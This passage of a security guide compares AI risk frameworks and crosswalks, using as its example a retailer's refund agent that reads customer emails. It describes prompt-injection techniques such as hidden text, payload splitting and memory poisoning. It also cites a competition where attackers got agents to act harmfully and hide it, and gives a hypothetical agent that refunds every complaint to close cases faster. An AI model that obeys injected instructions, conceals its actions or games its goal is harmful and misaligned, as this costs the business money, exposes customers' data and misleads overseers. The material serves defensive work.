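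Nguyen and colleagues compared what these frameworks cover. They submitted their study in March 2026 in response to a request for information from NIST. They first wrote a technical description of multi-agent systems, in which several agents share work, tools and memory. They then prompted a generative AI model to look for threats in each part of the description and to explain how each threat differed from the known risks of a single model.

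The AI model produced about 1,700 candidate threats. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them, and the researchers organised the results into 193 main threats in nine categories. For each threat, a framework scored 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for a direct and specific mitigation. Coverage is the share of threats on which a framework scored at least 2.

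| Name in the study | What the name refers to | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | Five OWASP documents, including the agentic Top 10 | 65.3% |
| CDAO toolkit | A US Defense Department toolkit for generative AI | 62.2% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD | A threat model and set of defences from two Amazon Web Services staff | 62.2% |
| MITRE ATLAS | The catalogue described above | 52.8% |
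| ENISA framework | The EU cybersecurity agency's 2023 guide | 50.8% |
| NIST AI RMF | The AI RMF together with NIST's attack taxonomy | 48.7% |
| Google | *An Introduction to Secure AI Agents*, a paper on agents | 44.0% |
| GAO framework | A 2021 guide from the US Congress's audit office | 40.9% |
| DIU guidelines | Responsible-AI worksheets from a US defence agency | 6.2% |

The middle column is important because several of the names are misleading. Google's score is for its paper on agents and isn't a reliable measure of SAIF. OWASP's 65.3% is for five documents combined, so a developer who reads only the Top 10 gets less coverage. NIST's score combines two publications, and its best results come from the taxonomy. A "Cisco" entry in the study is a tool for checking one communication protocol. Nguyen and colleagues did not score Cisco's integrated framework or the AI Controls Matrix.

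It is also unclear who scored the frameworks. Nguyen and colleagues write that "we" did. They describe how an AI model and an expert produced the list of threats, but they don't name the raters or give any measure of agreement between raters. The scores could be one person's judgement or a language model's, so a small gap, such as the one between NIST and Google, probably means little.

Different raters may not agree on how well a framework covers a threat. Chang and colleagues gave ATLAS a "No" for threats involving multiple agents and tools, while Nguyen and colleagues gave it the highest average of all sixteen frameworks for attacks that exploit trust between agents. The two teams used different definitions and may have looked at different versions, but a buyer who read only one of them would think the matter more settled than it is. Chang and colleagues compared Cisco's own framework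 with several others on seven dimensions chosen by Cisco's staff. Cisco's framework got a "Yes" on all seven, and no rival got more than one.

### The threats with the least coverage

Non-determinism, the tendency of a model to respond differently to the same input, was the category with the lowest average, at 1.231 on a scale that starts at 1. Data leakage was next at 1.340, then exploitation of trust between agents at 1.369. Poisoning of an agent's memory had the highest average, at only 1.578.

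Data leakage should worry the retailer, which ranks disclosure of customers' details near the top of its list. The Defense Department toolkit scored highest in that category, but its average of 1.71 still falls short of moderate guidance. Many of the items in that average are unusual, such as leaks through the memory of graphics processors, so the low score doesn't necessarily mean that the frameworks neglect a simple problem like an agent reading out someone's address.

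Five threats got the minimum score from all sixteen frameworks. Three of them involve specialised planning algorithms that a customer-service agent is unlikely to use. Another, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", is a catch-all category, so it is hard to see how any framework could offer a specific mitigation for it.

The overall ranking is a weak guide for the retailer because the study focuses on systems with several agents, and the retailer has only one. Only 7 of the 193 threats belong to the injection category, compared with 34 each for data leakage, non-determinism and trust, so a framework that ignored injection completely would lose less than four percentage points. On injection, OWASP, ATLAS and the Defense Department toolkit tied for first with an average of 2.14.

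Nguyen and colleagues' own averages contradict their statement that no framework covers a majority of the threats in any category. OWASP averaged 2.16 on identity and provenance (knowing which agent did what). Even if every threat it covered in that category had scored a 3, OWASP would have had to cover 58% of the category's threats to reach that average.

### Why coverage on paper is not protection

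Most of the coverage counted in the study is indirect. OWASP scored at least 2 on 126 threats but scored 3 on only 28 of them. The audit office's framework is a more extreme case. Its moderate scores on 79 threats placed it just behind Google's paper, yet Nguyen and colleagues themselves write that it has no specific technical controls. An auditor could use it to ask the retailer about who reviews the agent's refunds, which might lead to improvements, but the framework can't stop an injected email.

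The list of threats is uncertain too. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the listed attacks are plausible but may not have been carried out or confirmed in a real product. A framework could cover two hundred plausible attacks and still miss one that criminals regularly use.

Even a good framework helps only if an organisation implements the right parts. Huang and colleagues estimated how feasible various ATLAS techniques would be against five open-source AI projects, based on the controls visible in each project's files. They then repeated the calculation as if the projects had fully implemented a chosen set of controls. In KServe, a program for running models on servers, the number of techniques in the lowest feasibility band rose from two to nine. The worst-case risk did not change, because it came from techniques whose feasibility depended on controls outside the chosen set.

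This was a calculation that involved no attacks on the projects. The retailer could still easily end up in the same position if it completed every control for screening emails but none for the refund tool.

### An audit of government documents

In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) looked for recommendations that could weaken security if an organisation followed them exactly as written. They audited NIST's AI RMF, the UK data protection regulator's AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit, and the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI).

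Five researchers read the documents line by line and recorded 136 concerns: 78 in the NIST material, 30 in the UK toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. Their agreement was high, between 0.84 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They sorted the concerns by cause, such as vague wording or a missing procedure, and gave each concern a risk score by multiplying its probability (1 to 5) by its severity (1 to 4). Four industry experts then spent about an hour each checking a sample, with priority for the most serious concerns.

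The most quoted result from Madhavan and colleagues is the percentage of identified risks each standard leaves "unaddressed": 69.23% for NIST's framework, 75% for ALTAI and 80% for the UK toolkit. They calculated each percentage by dividing the number of concerns they rated high or extremely high by the number of all the concerns they found. The percentages therefore measure how many of their own criticisms they considered serious, not how many risks a standard fails to address. A standard whose only flaw was serious would score 100%, worse than a standard with a thousand mostly minor flaws.

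The arithmetic also has problems, at least in the first version of the paper, from February 2025. The text lists 49 serious concerns out of 78 for NIST, which is 63%, but a later passage gives 56.41%. By the same count, ALTAI comes to 61% and the UK toolkit to 63%, so the three documents are nearly equal. One table also swaps the counts for NIST and ALTAI. Madhavan and colleagues revised the paper in July 2025.

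Two of the other metrics are no more informative. The Root Cause Vulnerability Score is the share of total risk that comes from one kind of cause. The shares add up to 1, so their average depends only on the number of kinds. NIST and the UK toolkit each had four and averaged 0.25, while ALTAI had three and averaged 0.33. Madhavan and colleagues treat ALTAI's higher average as a sign of greater weakness, but any document with three kinds of cause would average 0.33.

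The Attack Vector Potential Index multiplies each cause's share of the concerns by its share of the risk and adds up the results. ALTAI scored highest, at 0.51, because 19 of its 28 concerns had the same cause. The index measures how concentrated the concerns are, which has little to do with how exposed a system is to attack.

The individual criticisms are more useful than the metrics. For example, Madhavan and colleagues object that the NIST material doesn't define "acceptable limits" or specify how often "regular tracking" should happen. They acknowledge that none of the documents was meant to be a detailed security standard, and NIST leaves such choices open on purpose. The retailer can use the criticisms as a list of details to decide for itself. It might set its acceptable limit at $1,000 a day in automatic refunds and define regular tracking as having someone read the refund log every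 morning.

The paper doesn't show that organisations following these documents had more security failures. Two of its real-world examples, a 2015 data breach at the insurer Anthem and a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car, happened before any of the three documents existed in their current form.

### One framework, one catalogue and one list

According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, a security standard has to specify which components need protection, which threats they face, and what counts as adequate protection for each. None of the documents in this section covers all three well, but a small combination comes close.

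The manager should start with one framework to divide up the system and assign responsibility for each part. SAIF's map, CoSAI's version of it, and the AI Controls Matrix all do this. The choice depends mostly on who will read the result. A technical team will find a map easier to use, while a large customer may ask for answers in the format of the matrix.

The manager next chooses one catalogue of threats to consult for the parts of the system that matter most. ATLAS is the sensible default because it includes case studies and many security teams already know ATT&CK. Cisco's catalogue is a reasonable alternative for a team that wants more detailed test cases or also needs to deal with harmful content.

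Developers then get one list to consult as they work. For an agent, that should be OWASP's agentic list. OWASP's older LLM list is enough for a system that only writes text for people to check.

The retailer still has to decide for itself what counts as adequate protection. It could require, for instance, that no test email produce an automatic refund above $50 or reveal another customer's address. Testers can measure results against a target like this, which they can't do with a completed checklist.

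In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) tried a similar combination, with NIST's AI RMF for governance, ATLAS for threats and OWASP's LLM list for tests. They also borrowed from SAIF when designing controls. They applied the method in a closed test environment to a chatbot that, like the retailer's agent, read customers' emails.

Researchers sent a chatbot 50 hostile prompts, three times each, and 80% of the attacks worked. They then stripped markup from the retrieved text and put markers around each email to separate it from the instructions. The attack success rate fell to 15% overall, and from 75% to 10% for instructions hidden in documents the chatbot looked up.

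The large improvement supports those two fixes more than it supports combining the frameworks. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz had no comparison team that worked without the frameworks, and they tested only one fairly small model. Attackers can also keep trying. If 10% of injected emails worked against the retailer, a hundred would still produce about ten improper refunds, or $2,000 at $200 each.

### Applying the procedure to the refund agent

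The retailer already takes its structure from SAIF, and the developers' list is the quickest addition. The table covers each of OWASP's ten agentic risks.

| OWASP item | What it would mean for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | A hidden memo in an email persuades the agent to pay |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses the refund tool for a claim with no basis |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | An attacker uses the agent's access to read other people's orders |
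| ASI04 Agentic Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities | Someone tampers with a plug-in the agent relies on |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Does not apply while the agent has no tool for running code |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | A false refund policy from one conversation influences later ones |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Does not apply to a single agent |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | Does not apply until other agents depend on this one |
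| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | The agent makes a convincing case for a false claim and an employee approves it |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent refunds every complaint because that closes cases faster |

Seven items apply, and the manager has already dealt with five of them under the names Google uses in SAIF. The other two, memory poisoning and misplaced human trust, are not listed separately among SAIF's fifteen risks, and the design should change to address both.

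To protect the agent's memory, the developers can keep each customer's conversations separate, so that a false policy in one can't affect another. OWASP also recommends checking what the agent writes to memory and being able to undo it. The employee who approves the agent's recommendation should see the customer's original email and the courier's record beside it, because an agent misled by an attacker may write a misleading summary.

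The retailer uses ATLAS to plan its tests. The manager needs to read only the techniques behind the three leading risks, not the whole catalogue. One technique, LLM Prompt Obfuscation, covers ways to hide an instruction, such as white letters on a white background. Testers could also try attachments, foreign languages and encoded text. They should include payload splitting, in which the attacker scatters pieces of an instruction through an innocent message. It was the most successful attack in Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's first round, with a 90% success rate.

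### The cost of overlap

Each extra framework adds work, much of which repeats what the team has already done. If checking one entry and recording the evidence takes half an hour, OWASP's agentic list, with 41 controls in LatticeFlow's version, would take about 20 hours. Cisco's 112 subtechniques would take 56 hours, and the AI Controls Matrix would take more than 120. A small retailer would do better to spend most of that time on the refund tool.

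Prompt injection, for example, appears in SAIF, both OWASP lists, ATLAS and Cisco's framework. The retailer can assess it once instead of five times by keeping a table in which each row lists a threat, the codes that different frameworks use for it, and a single link to the evidence. Others have already done part of the matching. CoSAI provides links to outside frameworks, and FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a page from a foundation for open-source software in finance, connects OWASP's items to the foundation's governance framework.

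Matching entries can still differ in scope. Agent Goal Hijack resembles prompt injection, but OWASP's definition also covers forged messages from other agents. An email filter would be relevant evidence against prompt injection but not against those forged messages. The manager should therefore read both definitions before reusing evidence, which takes a few minutes, much less time than a second assessment.

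The retailer should add a fourth document only if a contract or regulator requires it, or if a quick read of the document turns up a threat that would change the design. Memory poisoning and misplaced trust in the agent's recommendations both met the second condition, but a new name for prompt injection would not.

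## Fitting industry controls into government risk standards

The retailer's security manager now knows which attacks matter most and which controls should limit them. But senior managers usually have to decide how much money the company is willing to lose to false refunds, and whether the agent is worth having at all. Government risk standards are mostly about how to make those decisions.

A retailer that follows NIST's standards names someone to answer for the refunds its AI agent issues, estimates the likely losses, states how much loss it will accept, and later checks whether the estimate was right. That process includes nothing about instructions hidden in white text on a white background. SAIF covers hidden instructions and the controls against them, but it offers no way to decide whether a refund limit of $1,000 a day is too high.

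### Which framework sits on top?

Google calls SAIF an umbrella, which suggests that other guidance fits underneath it. NIST instead treats AI as one more subject for its existing frameworks. The main one is the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), a list of desired security outcomes for any organisation. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) adapt the CSF to AI and write that the result is "not meant to replace existing frameworks". In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA also put references to the CSF throughout their ten practices for incidents involving agents.

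NIST builds on SP 800-53 because, according to its *COSAiS Use Cases* page, many organisations already use the controls in SP 800-53 and have procedures for planning and checking them. Adding AI to those procedures should cost less than running a separate programme. The case for Google's arrangement is that a team building an AI product needs to see all of the product's risks in one place, and most of the more than a thousand controls and enhancements in SP 800-53 have nothing to do with models.

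The industry and government documents only partly overlap. SAIF covers only AI, so it can't be the overall framework for a security programme that also protects other systems, such as a payroll server. The AI RMF covers fairness and other subjects that SAIF mostly leaves out. SAIF's first core element is to extend existing security foundations to AI, which is close to NIST's position. The retailer already has a security programme, so it should probably add SAIF's controls to it. A start-up with one AI product and no security programme could reasonably start with SAIF and add the rest when a customer asks for it.

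### The AI RMF's four functions

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is the most general of the agency's AI documents. It has four functions. *Govern* applies across the whole organisation and covers its policies, responsibilities and attitude to risk. The other three mostly concern particular systems. *Map* covers a system's purpose, setting and potential harms, *Measure* covers testing and monitoring, and *Manage* covers choosing and carrying out a response to each risk.

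NIST divides the functions into 72 numbered outcomes, such as documenting how much risk the organisation will tolerate. None prescribes a particular technology. Security is part of only one of the seven characteristics NIST associates with trustworthy AI, so a team worried only about prompt injection through emails would find much of the framework irrelevant.

The AI RMF also comes with a playbook, a roadmap, several crosswalks (tables that match items in one framework to items in another) and an online resource centre that opened in March 2023 (NIST, 2025). The playbook suggests actions for each outcome, which makes it a better starting point for a small company than the framework itself.

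People easily confuse the AI RMF with NIST's older Risk Management Framework (RMF), which federal agencies use to select and check security controls for any kind of system. Under the RMF, a named senior official must formally accept the remaining risk before a system goes into use. The AI RMF includes a decision on whether to go ahead, but doesn't require this formal acceptance. The retailer could add that step with little effort by having its finance director sign a one-page statement of what the refund agent may lose.

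### The Generative AI Profile

A profile is a version of a general framework adapted to one subject. NIST published its Generative AI Profile in July 2024 as a companion to the AI RMF. It covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and lists about 200 suggested actions, each linked to an outcome in the AI RMF.

Prompt injection falls under information security, one of the Profile's twelve risks. The relevant outcome in the AI RMF is only that the organisation evaluates the system's security and resilience. The Profile also suggests attacking the system deliberately, with prompt injection among the methods. This is specific enough for a tester to act on, but they still need a catalogue such as ATLAS to decide what to put in the test emails.

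The retailer could concentrate on four of the twelve risks: information security, data privacy, problems with components from suppliers, and how people work with AI, including trusting it too much. Several of the others, such as help with building weapons, matter far more to the vendor.

### The Cyber AI Profile

The Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) is a profile of the CSF rather than the AI RMF, so it covers only cybersecurity and uses the CSF's six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The AI RMF also has a Govern function, but the CSF's version covers only cybersecurity risk.

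Megas and colleagues divide the subject into three focus areas. *Secure* covers protecting AI systems, such as the refund agent and its connection to the order database. *Defend* covers using AI for security work, such as flagging unusual patterns of refunds. *Thwart* covers attackers who use AI. A fraudster could have a model write a thousand different complaints about late parcels, so this area would matter to the retailer even if employees answered every email.

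For each CSF outcome, the draft sets out the three focus areas side by side. Its tables fill about 70 pages. Govern takes up 20 of them, more than Detect and Respond together, so even NIST's specialised security guidance for AI devotes a lot of space to who is responsible for what.

The document is a preliminary draft, so NIST still has to publish an initial public draft before the final version. The comment period ended on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three online working sessions in April and May. NIST's web page for the project, now called *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

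### The SP 800-53 overlays

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), better known as SP 800-53, is NIST's catalogue of individual controls. An overlay adapts these controls to one kind of system. To create one, NIST can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add advice on applying them, and fill in values that the catalogue leaves blank. For example, the catalogue has a control for reviewing logs but lets each organisation decide how often. An overlay for AI agents could set the interval to one day.

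NIST plans overlays for five use cases. It renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October 2026. The table gives examples of how the cases might look at the retailer.

| Use case | Example |
|---|---|
| Adapting and using generative AI | A model drafts replies for employees to send |
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | A model scores refund claims for likely fraud |
| Using a single agent | The refund agent |
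| Using several agents together | The refund agent asks a stock agent to send a replacement |
| Security controls for AI developers | The vendor trains the model |

So far, only the predictive case has an annotated outline, which NIST released for discussion on 8 January 2026. The retailer's case, the single agent, has a short description in a concept paper.

The developers' overlay could help the retailer indirectly. NIST proposes to link SP 800-53 to two guides for developers: SP 800-218A, on secure software development for generative AI, and a draft on preventing misuse of powerful models. The retailer can ask whether its vendor follows SP 800-218A without waiting for the overlay.

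### The taxonomy of attacks

NIST's attack taxonomy supplies vocabulary for the other documents. It classifies an attack by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when it happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The injected email is an attack on a generative model already in use, by someone who can add text to material the model reads but knows nothing about its weights. Data poisoning at the vendor would differ on nearly every point.

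Vassilev and colleagues released the latest draft on 9 November 2026. Its five authors include people from outside the agency, at Northeastern University, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs and the UK's AI Security Institute. They intend it partly as a common language for future standards.

The overlays project's page still names the 2025 edition of the taxonomy as one of its sources, but the taxonomy's new draft covers agents much more extensively. If NIST wrote the agent overlays from the older edition, it would probably have to revise them soon afterwards.

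### What is final and what is still a draft

The table shows where each document stood in December 2026.

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 | Final, January 2023 |
| SI RMF 2.0 | Draft, announced 9 December 2026 |
| Generative AI Profile | Final, July 2024 |
| CSF 2.0 | Final, February 2024 |
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| SP 800-53, Revision 5 | Final, 2020, with smaller updates since |
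| SP 800-53 overlays for AI | Concept paper for all five use cases, outline for one |
| Attack taxonomy, 2025 edition | Final |
| Attack taxonomy, 2026 edition | Initial public draft, comments due 18 December 2026 |

The AI RMF, the CSF and SP 800-53 have final editions, though the AI RMF's successor is still a draft. Most of NIST's guidance on securing agents is also a draft or a plan. One exception is the incident practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October as version 1.0, but those don't cover refunds triggered by an attacker's email. Megas and colleagues' draft includes a standard notice that current requirements and guidelines stay in force until NIST completes the new ones. A supplier that advertises "compliance" with the Cyber AI Profile or the agent overlays is therefore claiming to comply with guidance that NIST hasn't finished.

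NIST describes the SI RMF 2.0 as the successor to the AI RMF 1.0 and has invited public comment on it. The graphic accompanying the announcement still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, so NIST seems to have kept the framework's top level.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had already told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those edits would not change how the retailer handles an injected email. They may matter more for the Generative AI Profile, which lists information integrity and environmental impacts among its twelve risks and may need its own revision.

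The retailer should keep working from version 1.0 until NIST finishes the next version. It should also cite the version with every outcome number, because a new version can reword or renumber outcomes without changing the four functions.

### Taking one injected email through the AI RMF

The easiest way to judge a crosswalk is to follow one failure through it, here the email whose hidden text makes the agent pay a $200 refund.

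Under Govern, the retailer writes down who is responsible for what (GOVERN 2.1). The finance director might be responsible for the loss and the security manager for the controls. The retailer also needs a policy on supplier risks (GOVERN 6.1), which here means deciding what it expects from the vendor when an attack succeeds.

Under Map, the retailer estimates how likely the failure is and how much damage it would do (MAP 5.1). Suppose it expects 300 hostile emails a month and estimates from its tests that a tenth of them would produce a refund. At $200 each, those 30 refunds would cost $6,000 a month. If an employee has to approve any refund above $50, attackers will probably ask for $50, and the expected loss falls to $1,500. For simplicity, these figures leave out the savings from checking claims against courier records.

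In the worst case, a determined attacker could send many more than 300 emails and use up the whole $1,000 daily limit on automatic refunds. That would cost $30,000 over a 30-day month, twenty times the expected loss. The finance director needs to see both figures before setting a tolerance (MAP 1.5). If $30,000 is too much, lowering the limit to $200 a day would reduce the worst case to $6,000, but honest customers would have to wait for a person much more often.

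Under Measure, the retailer tests the agent's security and records the results (MEASURE 2.7). Under Manage, it chooses a response to the risk (MANAGE 1.3) and monitors the agent after launch (MANAGE 4.1). NIST's possible responses include accepting or avoiding the risk, so a retailer that decided not to let the agent handle refunds would also have followed the framework.

By the end of this process, the retailer has an owner, an estimate, a limit and a plan for testing, but no controls yet.

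### From the CSF to SP 800-53 and SAIF

The other frameworks provide the controls. In CSF codes, the letters stand for a function and a category, so PR.AA-05 is an outcome in the identity and access category of the Protect function. In SP 800-53, the letters stand for a control family, such as AC for access control, AU for audit and accountability, and SI for system and information integrity, which includes SI-10.

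| What the retailer wants | CSF 2.0 | SP 800-53 | SAIF | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can do only what its job requires (least privilege) | PR.AA-05, managed access permissions | AC-6, Least Privilege | Agent permissions | Well for access, badly for amounts |
| Text in an email can't act as an instruction (input validation) | No outcome specifically on this | SI-10, Information Input Validation | Input validation and sanitization | Similar names, different problem |
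| Staff can trace a refund to the email behind it (logging) | PR.PS-04, log records | AU-2, AU-3 and AU-12, on choosing, filling in and generating log records | Agent observability | Well, but the cause may be missing |
| A person approves large refunds | PR.AA-05, which includes separation of duties | AC-3(2), Dual Authorization | Agent user control | Partly |

The least-privilege row looks like the safest match. AC-6 covers both users and programs acting on their behalf, so it applies directly to an agent. The refund agent doesn't need to change prices or delete accounts, and AC-6 is a good basis for removing those permissions.

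But issuing refunds is the agent's job, so the hidden text makes the agent misuse a permission it is supposed to have. Security engineers call this problem a confused deputy. An auditor who examined only the agent's account would find nothing wrong with it. The controls in the refund tool limit the loss by checking the claim and capping the payments. Both controls fit under SAIF's agent permissions as the retailer has applied them, but a company could satisfy the usual reading of AC-6 without building either.

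The input-validation row is the loosest match. SI-10 covers checking the form of information, such as its length, range of values and characters. Nobody can define a valid customer email message as exactly as a programmer can define a valid order number. One SI-10 enhancement recommends separating data from commands, which stops SQL injection, but language models can't reliably keep the two separate.

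SI-10 is still useful for the refund tool, which receives an order number and perhaps an amount from the agent. Ordinary code can check both strictly. The retailer should therefore record SI-10 against the tool and list the email filter separately as a weaker measure. Otherwise the crosswalk could show input validation as satisfied by the filter alone, which would make the agent look much safer than it is.

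AU-3 requires log records to show what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who was involved. A record that the agent's account refunded order 48213 at 14:02 would contain most of this, but not the email, which an investigator would need to discover the hidden text. The catalogue lets an organisation add further details to its records, so the retailer can include the email.

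Keeping the emails conflicts with privacy because they contain names and addresses. SP 800-53 has another enhancement for limiting personal information in logs, and the retailer already deletes old emails on a schedule. It could keep emails related to refunds for, say, 90 days, and after that keep only the basic record. Someone has to choose that period, and a crosswalk won't show that two of its entries conflict.

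Dual Authorization has a similar problem. NIST designed it for actions that need two authorised people, mainly to stop a dishonest insider. An agent that recommends a refund and an employee who approves it don't count as two people, although the arrangement is closer to an independent check because the employee sees the original email.

### How to read a crosswalk

Most crosswalks put two codes in the same row without showing how much they have in common. The Secure Controls Framework is a catalogue that combines requirements from many standards. Its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) is more careful and gives each match with the AI RMF a type and a score. "Subset of" means one item lies entirely inside the other. "Intersects with" means they share some content but each also covers something else.

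GOVERN 1, on having risk policies in place, is a subset of the catalogue's general control on AI governance, with a score of 10. It also intersects with two other controls, each with a score of 8. A company with evidence for one of those two would have done much, but not all, of the work for GOVERN 1. The scores are the publisher's judgement, and an 8 doesn't mean that 80% of the work is done.

Under these definitions, every row of the retailer's table would be labeled "intersects with". The manager can reuse evidence across a row only after checking which part the two items share. In the input validation row, the shared part is the check on the refund tool.

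NIST has its own system for such links, called informative references. In August, NIST's *Using Informative References for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2026) announced the final version of a short guide to them, which includes examples of AI tools that help people use the data. Those tools could save the retailer hours of looking up codes, but they need checking, and NIST says their use should involve continuous evaluation. For example, a model asked to match the two frameworks could easily pair SI-10 with SAIF's input validation just because the names are so similar.

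### Should NIST set a tolerable level of risk?

The best-known complaint about the AI RMF is that NIST never specifies how much risk is too much. Madhavan and colleagues raised a version of it, objecting to undefined "acceptable limits". A company can therefore set a very high risk tolerance, document every step and follow the framework faithfully even though its system is dangerous.

NIST deliberately doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, because it depends on the organisation and the use. Losing $1,000 a day could close a small shop, while an airline might not notice. A single figure would be wrong for almost everyone, and a vague one would add little. NIST does set one outer limit in the AI RMF, though without a number. If a system is already causing severe harm or poses catastrophic risks, the organisation should stop developing or using the system until the organisation can manage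 the risk.

This defence works well for refunds, where the retailer loses its own money and so has a strong reason to set a sensible limit, but badly for customers' addresses. If the agent gives a woman's address to a violent former partner, she suffers far more than the company that accepted the risk. The critics are right in this case, and the tolerance has to be set at least partly outside the company, by data-protection law or a regulator.

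NIST's newer guidance on weighing risks has the same limitation. *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) introduced NIST's draft SP 800-221r1, on comparing technology risks, including those from AI, with a company's other risks. The draft promotes describing technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can decide where to spend. That would help the retailer's finance director compare false refunds with shoplifting. For a leaked address, the financial estimate would cover fines and lost business but could easily leave out the harm to the customer.

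Overlays could answer part of the complaint, because NIST can use them to fill in values that SP 800-53 leaves blank. The same interval for reviewing an agent's logs would suit both shops and airlines, but the same refund limit would not, so a retailer will always have to choose some of the values itself.

### Do voluntary standards arrive too late?

The dates support this criticism. NIST published its concept paper for the Cyber AI Profile in February 2025 and had not issued an initial public draft 22 months later. The overlays had been under way for 16 months, long enough for the retailer to have bought, launched and replaced its refund agent, and four of the five still had no outline.

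The drafts can also be out of date when they appear. Melissa Ruzzi, director of AI at AppOmni, objected that the Cyber AI Profile had no guidance for systems in which one AI directs another (SiliconANGLE, 2025). AppOmni sells security products, so she may have an interest in pointing out gaps, but a year later NIST still had no overlay for those systems.

Incident response has a similar gap. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reported on a meeting of more than 400 people in May. The remaining work included updating SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to incident response, and dividing responsibilities more clearly among model developers, the companies that deploy models, and users. If injected emails drained the retailer's refund budget, NIST's current guidance wouldn't specify how much help the vendor owed the retailer, so their contract would have to.

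Some of the delay comes from consultation. NIST consulted a community of more than 6,500 people on the Cyber AI Profile, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That many people can catch mistakes that a small team would miss, and companies may be more willing to adopt a document they helped write. Some also worry about NIST changing things too often. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the Profile's stability over time among the main themes of a meeting that January. Users have to check their crosswalks again with every new edition.

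NIST can move faster when it amends an existing document. In July 2025 it proposed changes to SP 800-53 on secure software patches, took comments for two weeks, and then said it expected to issue the new release in the coming weeks. A few additions to AC-6 and AU-3 for agents might therefore reach the retailer sooner than a complete overlay.

The delay also does less damage than the dates suggest. AC-6 and the logging controls predate refund agents that run on language models, and with the adjustments above they cover permissions and investigation fairly well, so the retailer can use them today. It has to wait or rely on industry frameworks mainly for guidance on text that a model may mistake for an instruction. Even a finished standard couldn't solve that problem, because nobody has a reliable technical solution.

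The complaint is also that the standards are voluntary, since a company could ignore even one that arrived on time. Some companies still face outside pressure to follow them. Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026) notes that no financial regulator has adopted the AI RMF as a rule, but argues that supervisors increasingly expect the kind of governance and testing it describes. The consultancy behind the guide has an interest in persuading banks of this. The retailer has no such supervisor, so its strongest reason to follow the AI RMF may be a large business customer that asks about it before signing a contract.

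## Adding controls for AI agents

NIST and Google published their general AI frameworks in 2023, when a typical new AI product was a chatbot. A chatbot that follows a hidden instruction produces a bad answer, which someone usually reads before anything else happens. An agent that handles a retailer's email can follow a hidden instruction in a message and pay a stranger $200 before any employee has seen it.

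Agents are riskier because they hold credentials, read text written by strangers, and act on what they read. Taking away any one of these would remove most of the danger. An agent without access to the refund tool couldn't pay anyone, one that read only staff memos would rarely read an attacker's text, and one that only drafted replies would leave the decision to an employee. But the retailer needs all three, because it bought the agent to answer customers and pay refunds without an employee.

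Many older controls fit agents badly. Filters on a chatbot's output are meant to protect a human reader, so they don't help much when an agent's output is a request to a tool that issues refunds. Access controls run into the confused-deputy problem, because an attacker can trick the agent into misusing its permission to issue refunds.

Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) also point out in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* that an agent usually plans in a loop, reading the result of one step before choosing the next, so each pass gives hostile text another chance to change the plan. The retailer's agent might read an email, look up the order, and then read the delivery note stored with it. That note could contain hostile text because a customer typed it, even though it is stored in the retailer's own database.

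### Thirteen models under attack

The best public evidence on how often such attacks work comes from a competition in late 2025. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for weaknesses, ran it with the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by planting hostile text in material an agent would read. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply.

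Participants made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%, and every model failed at least once.

| Model | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (highest) | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (lowest) | 0.5% |

Agents that use business tools, as the retailer's does, were easier to attack (4.8%) than agents that operate a computer through its screen (3.1%) or write code (2.5%). Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best, but participants saw each model under a random false name, so they could not easily have favoured one developer.

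These rates probably understate the retailer's risk in one respect, because a false refund costs $200 whether or not the agent hides it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its rate in the table. More robust models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, did so in 1% to 3%.

In other respects the rates are too high. Participants could see the whole conversation in advance and knew which action to aim for, while a thief writing to the retailer's inbox would know much less. The organisers had also asked vendors to switch off their extra filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the results an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

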